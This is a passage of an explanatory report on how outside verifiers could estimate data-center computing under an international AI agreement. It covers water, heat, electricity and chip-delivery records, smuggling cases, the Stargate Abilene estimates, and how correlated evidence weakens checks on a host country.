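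A false reading would be easier to hide in a large water system than in an electricity market, because water systems routinely lose a tenth or more of their supply to leaks. It would be difficult to hide in a small town, where a data center could need more water than the system has to spare. The example site needs 1.3 million gallons a day, while a 2006 national survey cited by Han and colleagues found that systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had average spare treatment capacity of 0.84 million gallons a day.

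The water supplier may still depend on the data-center operator. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google has invested almost $29 million in the city's water system in exchange for tax breaks, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). The city released ten years of Google's water records only after a long legal fight, ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply* reports.

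Those records put Google's 2021 water use at about 355 million gallons, while Google's *2023 Data Center Water Profile* (2023) gives almost 275 million. The figures are compatible if the first is the water supplied and the second is the part that evaporated. The difference would then be tower discharge, and R would be about 4.4. At 0.85 to 1.7 liters per kilowatt-hour, evaporating 275 million gallons in a year takes an average of 70 to 140 megawatts of heat. Any heat removed without using water would be additional.

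A discharge permit limits what a site may release, for example by volume, temperature or chemical content. In the United States, a host that discharges into a river normally takes the measurements itself and reports them to the regulator, often monthly, though the regulator can inspect. Data on water sent to a municipal sewer are better evidence if the sewer company has its own meter, because the host doesn't take the readings.

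River gauges usually belong to neither the data center's operator nor the party checking it. The US Geological Survey runs many of the American ones, which record water temperature about every 15 minutes, to within about 0.2°C. But 100 megawatts of heat, once fully mixed, would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic meters a second by only 0.24°C, which is close to the gauge's margin of error. A gauge could therefore detect a site on a small stream but would probably miss one on a large river.

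### Measuring flow and temperature

For once-through cooling, the calculation doesn't depend on evaporation:

heat = flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise

Water absorbs 4.18 megajoules of heat per cubic meter for each degree it warms. If 3 cubic meters a second pass through the site and warm by 8 degrees, they carry away about 100 megawatts of heat. With a flow meter accurate to 2 percent and two thermometers accurate to 0.1 degrees each, the error is at most about 4.5 percent. If the host pumps the water faster, the temperature rise falls in proportion, so the calculated heat stays the same but the measurement becomes less precise. At four times the flow, the water warms by only 2 degrees, and the thermometers alone could cause an error of 10 percent.

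Heat sold to a district heating network passes through a similar meter, which the buyer uses for billing. Under the European standard EN 1434, the permitted errors of a common class of heat meter add up to a little under 4 percent at a temperature difference of 20 degrees. Commercial incentives offer less protection than they do for electricity, because if the meter reads low, the network has little reason to complain about free heat. Networks also need much less heat in summer, when the site has to release the rest elsewhere, so the heat sold usually gives only a minimum for the site's power use.

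### Testing water against electricity at Meta's sites

Instead of working from the physics, analysts often use water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates a site's water use by dividing its electricity use by its PUE and multiplying by its WUE. A verifier could reverse the calculation to estimate electricity use from water use, but individual sites do not consistently disclose their WUE, so the paper assumes a range. Company averages are a poor substitute, ranging from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour among the twelve companies that Han and colleagues list.

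*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study funded by Amazon's cloud division, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no water usage effectiveness (WUE) figure. Some of the others count all the water they take in, while some count only what they consume. Published totals may also include water used by power stations, which for Meta was about 24 times what its data centers used, according to a calculation reported in Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026).

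Meta publishes electricity use and water withdrawal for each of its named sites, so the relationship between the two can be tested directly. The table shows 2024 figures for seven of these sites.

| Site | Electricity (GWh) | Water (million liters) | Liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prineville, Oregon | 1,728 | 328 | 0.19 |
| Altoona, Iowa | 1,585 | 242 | 0.15 |
| Eagle Mountain, Utah | 1,116 | 133 | 0.12 |
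| Clonee, Ireland | 1,077 | 571 | 0.53 |
| Odense, Denmark | 569 | 292 | 0.51 |
| Forest City, North Carolina | 536 | 16 | 0.03 |
| Gallatin, Tennessee | 360 | 205 | 0.57 |

Odense and Forest City used similar amounts of electricity, but Odense took in 18 times as much water. Across the 16 sites that used more than 300 GWh, differences in electricity use account for only about a fifth of the variation in water intake. A verifier who estimated each site's electricity use by dividing its water intake by the 16-site average of 0.21 liters per kilowatt-hour would be within a factor of two at 10 of the sites.

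Comparing a site with its own past should work better, since the climate and most of the equipment stay the same. Fourteen sites used more than 300 GWh of electricity in both 2023 and 2024. Multiplying each site's 2024 water use by its 2023 ratio of electricity to water gives an estimate of its 2024 electricity use. The estimate is within 10 percent at four sites and within a factor of 1.4 at eight. At Forest City, it is 148 GWh instead of 536. At New Albany, Ohio, electricity use fell by a third while water use rose by 19 percent.

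The ratio of water to electricity can change much more over longer periods. Prineville used two and a half times as much electricity in 2024 as in 2020, but 26 percent less water. A verifier using the 2020 ratio would have estimated the site's 2024 electricity use at about 506 GWh, less than a third of the true figure.

Meta's sites are a hard test, because the company uses water mainly for evaporative cooling in summer and for humidifying the air. At the 16 larger sites, evaporation probably removes only about a tenth of the heat. Sites that run cooling towers all year should give better results, but public data to test this are scarce. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) takes water withdrawal, water consumption and PUE for six campuses from Google's 2025 report, but none of these figures shows how much electricity the campuses used.

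The figures also come from the host, and outside auditors gave only limited assurance on selected ones. In Meta's table of water consumption, the 2021 entries for data centers and offices are 162 and 2,406 million liters. The same two numbers appear further down as consumption in areas with and without water stress, so someone evidently copied them into the wrong rows. A verifier should get the readings from the utility.

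### Sites that evaporate nothing

At a site with only dry coolers, water records can't be used to estimate the load. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 megawatts of IT power takes roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million liters. The host fills the loop once, using less water than evaporates in half a day in the tower example. After that, the water bill can be near zero whether the site is idle or fully loaded.

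Such sites may become more common. Axios reports that companies are increasingly replacing water-intensive cooling with systems that use more energy. Google has designed its new data center in Horndal, Sweden, to be air-cooled, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*. The newest AI servers make this easier because they tolerate warmer coolant. Masanet calculates that if the coolant can enter the racks at 45 °C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller in outside air of up to 40 °C.

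The verifier can still calculate the heat at these sites from flow and temperature, but the instruments have to go on the pipes between the data hall and the coolers. The verifier would also need to know the coolant's composition, because a mixture of water and antifreeze can carry up to a tenth less heat per degree than pure water. This requires the host's consent, and a verifier with that much access could install its own electricity meter instead. A heat meter would still have the advantage of also registering power from a cable or generator that the host had not declared.

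## What do deliveries of chips and equipment reveal?

Power and heat measurements can't identify the chips in a hall, and the type of chip was the largest uncertainty in converting energy to FLOP. Delivery records could remove most of that uncertainty, because an invoice normally lists the chip model. They can also put an upper bound on a site's computing without electricity data. A site with only 100,000 H100s, for example, can perform at most 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

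### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors check a country's uranium by adding up what it had, made and imported, subtracting what it exported or used, and comparing the result with what they find. The same method works for chips:

unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips lost or retired − chips declared

If the host is honest and the records are perfect, the result is zero. A positive result means that the host has undeclared chips or that some of the records are wrong. In the invented example below, a country should have 2.4 million H100s.

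| Entry | Chips | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 30,000 (3%) |
| Made or imported since | 2,000,000 | 40,000 (2%) |
| Exported | 400,000 | 20,000 (5%) |
| Lost or retired | 200,000 | 40,000 (20%) |
| Expected stock | 2,400,000 | 67,000 (2.8%) |

The last row assumes that the errors are independent. If they all fell in the same direction, they would add up to 130,000 chips, more than the example site holds. Even if the errors are independent, the host could leave 67,000 H100s out of its declaration without causing an unusual discrepancy. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, those chips would perform about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 42 times the 10^25 threshold.

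A host could easily hide working chips by reporting them as retired. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years, so a country with a steady stock of 2.4 million would retire between 400,000 and 800,000 a year. If it reported 50,000 working chips as scrap, a verifier who didn't see them destroyed would have no reason to doubt the report.

Honest mistakes in counting chips can be just as large. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimates of who owns the world's chips because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent. That is close to the 1.1 million at Colossus 2, the site with the most computing capacity in Epoch AI's database.

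### From the chip factory to the loading dock

The records that go into the balance come from several organizations, and most of them don't identify a site.

| Record | Who keeps it | When an outsider could see it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output and sales | Chip factories and designers | Revenue every quarter, exact counts rarely | The first buyer |
| Export licenses | The exporting government | Before shipment, if it shares them | A stated end user |
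| Customs entries | Both governments | Monthly totals, weeks or months late | A country |
| Server orders | Server assemblers | At shipment, if they cooperate | A delivery address |
| Transformers, generators and chillers | Manufacturers, haulers and permit offices | Often months before opening | Usually a site |

Outsiders normally have to estimate how many chips Nvidia has shipped. Epoch AI splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI hardware among its chip models, then divides each share by the chip's estimated price. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on these estimates when he said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only 2 percent, but Epoch underestimated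 computing capacity by 7 percent, or about 850,000 H100-equivalents, because it undercounted Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

A regulator with access to Nvidia's own counts would avoid this error. It could also check those counts against records from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, because a designer that understated its output would have to account for silicon wafers that its reported chips didn't use. Epoch AI already estimates how many wafers and how much chip packaging and specialized memory each leading designer uses per quarter.

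Customs data are public, but their categories are too broad to isolate AI hardware. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) measures trade in AI hardware with three product codes, which include some ordinary computers and omit some AI equipment. It reports that from January to July 2025, Taiwan recorded $61.5 billion in exports to the United States under these codes, while the United States recorded $59.4 billion in imports from Taiwan. The totals agree to within 4 percent, but the $2.1 billion difference is enough to buy about 50,000 chips at $40,000 per chip, including servers.

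The two countries' figures match much less closely for individual codes. Under one code, Taiwan recorded $32.7 billion and the United States $8.8 billion. Neither government had an obvious reason to mislead the other, so a verifier could not take a similar gap in a host's records as evidence of cheating.

The server assembler's records are the first in the supply chain that can routinely identify a site. Most Nvidia chips reach data centers inside servers built by other companies, such as Dell and Super Micro. An assembler knows where it sent each server and can record the serial numbers of the chips inside. These records are confidential, and they don't prove that the servers stayed at the delivery address.

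Heavy electrical equipment is harder to move after delivery than chips are. A large transformer can weigh over 100 tonnes, so it needs a special vehicle, usually a road permit, and a prepared foundation. It often arrives well before the servers. But factories use the same transformers, and there is no public record of these deliveries comparable to customs data. Epoch AI instead counts generators and chillers using permits and photographs.

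The chips themselves are easy to transport. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 12,500 servers at the example site weigh about 1,600 tonnes. They would fill a few hundred trucks at most, arriving over weeks or months, and occasional satellite images would show almost none of those trucks.

### Chips that went somewhere else

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available test of whether sales records are reliable. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and sent servers through third countries. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*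 reports that the countries were Malaysia and Singapore, and that the paperwork listed buyers and destinations that needed no license. If so, the government had no license application to check, and the invoices and customs forms would have agreed because they repeated the same false statement.

In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people connected with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. The company is not a defendant.

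According to the indictment, Sun helped set up "dummy" servers in December 2025 for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector who only counts boxes can miss the substitution. The deception would be much harder if the inspector chose serial numbers at random and switched those machines on.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations of smuggling through 2025 to get nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Many of the allegations are unproven. Even the Super Micro indictment explicitly states only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025. But some smuggling must also have gone undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

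After adjusting for doubtful allegations and undetected cases, Epoch gets a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sells, gives 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled. Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000, but it isn't independent support for the CNAS estimate because Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

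The same report compares one company's chip imports with the chips listed at its sites. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to press reports. Nvidia listed equipment containing about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or may have been in storage or transit when Nvidia made its list. Epoch says it's possible that none were diverted. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but this doesn't establish where the chips are.

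C4ADS also searched records of individual shipments and found 50 that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the amount in the Super Micro case. This method works only if the goods are described truthfully. When Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, the paperwork listed them as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

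Comparing one country's export records with the other's import records can reveal more than either set alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though goods that merely pass through a country can also cause such gaps. If the servers were smuggled, China's figure was probably more accurate, because selling them in China was legal and importers had little reason to lie. An agreement that limited China's computing might give its government a reason to change its figure, which would make the comparison less useful.

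In all these cases, the dispute is about where the chips went, and nobody claims that Nvidia miscounted them. Sales records therefore seem fairly reliable for the world total but much less so for any one country. Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's stock but would be roughly a third of China's.

### Why half the world's AI computing is missing from the map

Sales records give a total that researchers can compare with the sites they know about. Epoch AI estimates that its site database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has added to the database, not in hidden ones.

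Epoch gives several reasons for the gap. Sites under 100 megawatts attract little news but can add up to a lot of computing. Most of the database covers the United States, and many local governments elsewhere don't publish permits. With some exceptions, Epoch also leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Even large sites can go unnoticed for a while. Epoch's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio by accident while looking for a Meta site in the same business park.

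The ownership figures also suggest that concealment is a minor cause. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and none of them is known to hide whole data centers. Even at the top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips made up about 8 percent of the stock, and many of them may be in data centers that Chinese companies operate openly.

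A concealed site could still be part of the 54 percent of computing capacity not accounted for by known sites. Subtracting the known sites from the total could not reveal it, because the 90 percent interval is 49 percentage points wide. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the level at the end of 2025, the interval spans almost 10 million H100-equivalents, or nine sites the size of Colossus 2.

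An agreement could narrow the gap by requiring hosts to declare their small and old sites too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites. A host could divide 67,000 undeclared chips among 30 buildings, each drawing about 4 megawatts, and none would look unusual from above.

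### The buyer may not be the user

A perfect delivery record shows only that the chips arrived. They might still be in their crates three months later. Once installed, they can train a model one day and answer customers' requests the next. The work can change, or a different company can start using the chips, without anything entering or leaving the site.

Leasing makes this a common problem. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most of the companies developing the most advanced AI don't own the chips they use. OpenAI, for example, rents its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch lists Oracle as the owner of the Stargate site in Abilene, so the shipping papers for the chips there might not mention OpenAI. The lease and billing records would identify the tenant, but the cloud company keeps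 them, and the verifier may be checking that same company.

The user can also be in another country. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia servers there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025), which repeats a Wall Street Journal story, says Malaysia's trade ministry was verifying it. In such a case, no chip crosses China's border, so the chips would correctly appear in Malaysia's balance and not in China's.

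American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so they have little need to hide it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes remote access in its estimate that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents available, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. An agreement would have to specify whether it limits the computing on a country's territory or the computing that country's companies use anywhere. Delivery records help verify the first limit, but verifying the second would also require customer records from cloud companies in other countries.

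### When the host country makes its own chips

Imported chips appear in the records of a foreign seller and a foreign customs office. If a country makes its own chips, its government may control all the production and sales records.

Outsiders may know little about China's AI chip production. Epoch AI can check its Nvidia estimates against the company's published revenue, but for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, it relies on third-party analysts. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI.

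Analysts often start from factory capacity. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. In its baseline scenario, at most 20,000 of these were for Huawei's Ascend chips. If each wafer has room for 75 large dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a chip), 20,000 wafers would produce 1.5 million dies a month before defects. At an assumed yield of 30 percent, 450,000 would work, and at 60 percent, 900,000 would. Without SMIC's yield data, an outsider who counted every wafer going in still couldn't tell which figure was right.

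Even domestic chips may need foreign parts. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A verifier could therefore use foreign memory makers' sales records to estimate the maximum number of chips Huawei can finish. But IFP, an American think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled memory and dies before the export controls took effect, and that TSMC made over three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules. A verifier who began counting today would need to know how many of these parts were left, or the starting inventory would be wrong.

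The United States has less direct control over production records, since TSMC makes most American companies' AI chips in Taiwan. That might not reassure a Chinese verifier, because Taiwan depends on American military support. Some American chips are also never sold to an outside customer. Google designs its own chips and installs many of them in its own data centers, so the main commercial records for those chips are between Google, TSMC and Broadcom, which handles the orders.

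For now, the uncertainty about Chinese production is small compared with world output but large compared with a single site. For every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes, Huawei would make up to 400,000. If outsiders failed to count a third of those 400,000, they would miss about 133,000, more than the example site holds. Inspectors could count finished chips directly at the few factories that can make advanced ones. Wasil and colleagues include such inspections among their methods but classify them as needing the host country's approval.

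## How much more do the signals show together?

A delivery record can identify the chips in a hall, a utility meter can show how much electricity they used, and fast power readings can suggest whether the chips were training a model. A verifier learns more from all three than from one, but how much more depends on whether the signals measure different things and whether a single mistake or liar could make them all wrong.

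### When averaging helps

Suppose a verifier has several estimates of a site's IT power, each typically off by 20 percent, with unrelated errors. One might be too high because the analyst misjudged the size of a fan, and another too low because a permit was out of date. Averaging the estimates partly cancels these errors. The typical error of the average is 20 percent divided by the square root of the number of estimates, so four estimates reduce it to 10 percent.

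Now suppose that every estimate also relies on the same PUE, which may be wrong by 10 percent. If the assumed PUE is too low, every estimate of IT power is too high by the same proportion, and averaging doesn't correct it:

error of the average = √(shared error² + separate error² ÷ number of estimates)

| Number of estimates | Separate errors only | With a shared 10% error as well |
|---|---|---|
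| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 4 | 10% | 14% |
| 16 | 5% | 11% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

After the first few, more estimates that use the PUE add almost nothing. An estimate that doesn't use it, such as the number of chips multiplied by the power each chip needs, would help the verifier more.

The signals also share an assumption about the type of chip. At the example site with 100,000 H100s, the electricity meter and a heat measurement might both give about 377 GWh for the quarter, which converts to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the host has secretly installed chips that are twice as efficient, the two estimates will still agree, but both will be half the true figure.

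Averaging also helps little when one signal is far more precise than the rest. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of each error, so a satellite estimate with an error of 40 percent should get 1/6,400 of the weight of a meter with an error of half a percent. The satellite image can still expose a gross error in the meter reading, but to find one the verifier should compare the signals instead of averaging them. If the meter reads 120 megawatts and the heat indicates 174, give or take 8, the gap is almost seven times the error, which is far too large to be chance.

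### Six estimates for one building in Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight data-center buildings. The developer Crusoe built them, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six sources that put each building's facility power capacity between 139 and 190 megawatts. Its researchers compared the values and judged 147 megawatts the most trustworthy and consistent.

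Some of the six are direct reports of capacity, and others come from Epoch's cooling and chip models. The table gives four estimates of similar kinds, calculated from published figures. They may not match Epoch's own calculations, but they show how much such estimates have in common.

| Starting point | Calculation | Megawatts per building | Source of the main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the whole site | 1,200 ÷ 8 | 150 | Crusoe |
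| IT power per building | 103 × 1.4 | 144 | Crusoe |
| Chips per building | 50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.4 | 146 | Crusoe |
| Substations | (1,000 + 200) ÷ 8 | 150 | A construction firm's profile of the project |

Crusoe (2025) announced the total of 1.2 gigawatts and the design limit of 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips per building. The other two starting figures appear in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, its database entry for the site. The chip calculation assumes 1.2 kilowatts per chip and uses Epoch's factor of 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the hall.

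The four results are within about 4 percent of one another, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because three of them begin with a number from Crusoe and the fourth comes from a firm with its own connection to the project. A developer plans the chips, cooling and substations to fit together, so its figures should agree whether or not it has installed everything.

Two of the estimates also share Epoch's default peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of about 1.3. With that value, both estimates fall to about 135 megawatts, below the lowest of Epoch's six.

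An estimate from the cooling equipment is more independent, because anyone with a sharp enough image can count the chillers. Epoch's method still multiplies by the peak PUE, so an error in the PUE would affect this estimate too. If six estimates each had a separate error of 20 percent, their average would be off by about 8 percent. If the six came from only three separate sources, the average would be off by closer to 12 percent.

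Even a rough independent estimate can settle an ambiguity, though. A GB200 is a unit with two processors, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. Epoch assumes 50,000 because that is what the industry usually means. A count of 100,000 would imply 292 megawatts per building, far above the highest of the six estimates, so an image-based figure accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is enough to make that count unlikely.

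### Two sources that agreed on the wrong date

Epoch's dates for Abilene show the same problem with agreement. On 24 March 2026, a satellite image showed Buildings 3 and 4 apparently complete, and a regulatory filing listed Building 4 as due by then. Epoch estimated that both had opened by 1 April. Three weeks later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, about the IT power of two buildings. Epoch then moved the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

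The image and the filing both supported the date, but only on the assumption that a company starts using a building as soon as it is finished. A better clue in the image was that fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the two already running. But the decisive correction came from Oracle, and a verifier who distrusted the host couldn't have relied on it.

A wrong date can also cause errors in other estimates. Epoch AI expected Building 8 to open in early November 2026 because in March it looked the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, seven months before Building 3 was thought to have opened in April. With Epoch's corrected date of late May for Building 3, the interval is eight months, and by the same reasoning Building 8 would open in late November.

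In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 megawatts to its customer. That is exactly six times Crusoe's figure of 103 megawatts. Separate measurements of six working buildings would be unlikely to add up to exactly that total, so Oracle was almost certainly repeating the design figure.

Some of the other signals would be weak at Abilene. The utility's meter would miss any power supplied by on-site gas turbines, and Cleanview found permit documents for turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, about 31 percent of the finished site's capacity. Water records would be almost useless. Crusoe states that its data centers use sealed cooling loops without evaporation, and that a 200-megawatt facility needs about 910,000 gallons of water a year. Cooling towers at a site of that size would evaporate that much in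 half a day.

### What a second warning is worth

Often the verifier wants to know whether the host broke the agreement, which isn't a quantity that can be averaged. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence on such a question:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the host is cheating ÷ chance if it is honest)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence fits cheating and honesty equally well, and the odds don't change.

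In a hypothetical example, 500 of 10,000 sites are cheating. The verifier checks each site's electricity and water records for signs of more activity than the host declared. Each type of record flags 60 percent of the cheating sites and 10 percent of the honest ones, so a flag from either type has a likelihood ratio of 6.

If the two records are independent, both flag a cheating site 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and an honest site 1 percent of the time. A site with two warnings is then more likely than not to be cheating.

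Now suppose one city utility supplies both electricity and water, and most false alarms happen because it has assigned a neighbor's meters to the site's account. Each record on its own is as accurate as before. But when one record flags a site, the other also flags it 70 percent of the time if the site is honest and 80 percent of the time if it is cheating.

| Evidence | Cheating sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is cheating |
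|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 300 | 950 | 24% |
| Two independent records | 180 | 95 | 65% |
| Two records from one utility | 240 | 665 | 27% |
| The same two, plus a foreign satellite | 144 | 67 | 68% |

The second record raises the probability from 24 to 65 percent if it is independent, but only to 27 percent if it comes from the same utility. The last row adds a satellite signal with the same 60 and 10 percent rates. Its errors are unrelated to the utility's accounts, so it raises the probability far more than a second record from the same utility does.

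Shared control weakens the evidence even more when neither record flags a site. If the records are independent, such a site has only about a 1 percent chance of cheating, down from 5 percent before the check. But if the host is a government that owns the utility and has both records falsified whenever it cheats, all 500 cheating sites pass, along with 7,695 honest ones. The chance that a passing site is cheating is then 6 percent, slightly higher than before the check, because false alarms exclude some honest sites but no cheating ones.

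Choosing the numbers would be the hard part in practice. For most outside signals, nobody has published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, let alone how often two signals fail together.

### Records under one government

A government that can compromise electricity records may also be able to compromise records from the water company, the customs service and the permit office. If all of these records support a declaration, the verifier should count their agreement as roughly one piece of evidence.

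That government still doesn't control foreign satellites or the sales records of foreign chip makers. It can't edit an image on another country's server, but it can change what the satellite photographs. A single canopy over the cooling equipment could spoil both ordinary and thermal images, whichever company takes them, so two satellites are less independent than they look.

Wasil and colleagues compare verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, with one method covering the holes in another. They suggest that energy monitoring could find a data center hidden from satellites, and that customs data could support the energy records. This works against a company, but a government that runs both the grid and the customs service could evade both checks.

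A satellite image can still limit how much the government can lie about a site's capacity. Suppose the government declares 50 megawatts for the 174-megawatt example site and adjusts all its records to match. Visible cooling equipment for 174 megawatts would contradict this even if the analyst's estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4. The image couldn't rule out a declaration of 130 megawatts, which is within that margin of error.

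### The signals side by side

The precision figures in the table apply to the quantity in the second column. Converting that quantity into FLOP adds a much larger error. The delays apply only if whoever holds a record is willing to release it.

| Signal | What it measures | Precision | Delay | Who controls it | Main innocent explanation for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's revenue meter | Energy from the grid | About 0.5% | A day to a month | Utility | On-site generation or another tenant |
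| Flows on neighboring lines | Load on the whole substation | About 2% | Seconds to days | Grid operator | Another customer on the substation |
| Fast meter at the boundary | Iteration cadence | At least 96% of training windows detected, in simulation | Minutes to a day | Verifier, if it owns the meter | Batch inference or permitted training |
| Gas meter | Fuel for on-site generation | About 14% for the electricity produced | Up to a month | Gas company | More or less efficient turbines |
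| Ordinary satellite image | Power capacity | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | Days, or longer under cloud | Satellite company | Spare equipment for later growth |
| Thermal image | Whether equipment is warm | Untested for megawatts | Days to weeks | Satellite company | Weather, or a test run |
| Water meter | Water supplied for cooling | About 2% for volume, often far worse for heat | Up to a month | Water utility | A change of cooling mode |
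| Flow and temperature of warm water | Heat released | About 4.5% | Hours | Owner of the instruments | Heat leaving by another route |
| Sales and delivery records | Number and type of chips | About 3% for a country, in the earlier example | Weeks to months | Sellers and customs offices | Chips in storage or resold |
| Permits | Planned capacity | Varies | Often available before construction | Host writes them, regulator keeps them | A change of plan |

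Only two of the ten signals come close to showing what the verifier most wants to know. Delivery records can identify the chips, and the fast meter can suggest that they are training a model. The other eight concern energy, heat or capacity, so they are mostly useful for checking one another.

### A site that is smaller than its owner claims

According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced that his company's new site had reached 1 gigawatt, but an image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch's cooling model could in principle be off by a factor of two, but even 700 megawatts of cooling can't support a gigawatt of computing for long. The utility's energized capacity, a turbine count and delivery records could each also test the claim. A large exaggeration is easy to contradict because computing needs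 power, cooling and equipment at the same time, and the host has to explain each one that is missing.

Under an agreement, a host might overstate the number of chips at one site to hide chips at another. Suppose it receives 100,000 H100s, declares them all at the example site and moves 40,000 to a secret location. Delivery records show 100,000 chips arriving, and the cooling and grid connection fit that number because the host built the site for it. However, the meter shows about 226 GWh for the quarter, while the verifier expects 377 GWh.

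The host could say that its chips were lightly loaded. It could also make up the difference with 70 megawatts of electric heaters, which would also give off the right amount of heat. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost $7.5 million a quarter, which is little compared with the $1.6 billion the hidden hardware is worth at $40,000 per chip, including servers. Every signal in the table, except perhaps the fast meter, would then match the false declaration, and the verifier would have to send someone to count the chips.

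### A site that is running when it should be idle

Outside signals are most useful when the host has promised to switch a site off. If the host claims the example site is closed for the quarter but runs it at full load, the meter will show 377 GWh. Servers left on but idle would use only about 45 GWh. Line flows would reveal the load if someone had falsified the meter, and a gas bill would reveal on-site generation. Cooling towers would need water, and a thermal image would show warm equipment. Each of these signals could have an innocent explanation on its own, but it is hard to think of one that explains them all.

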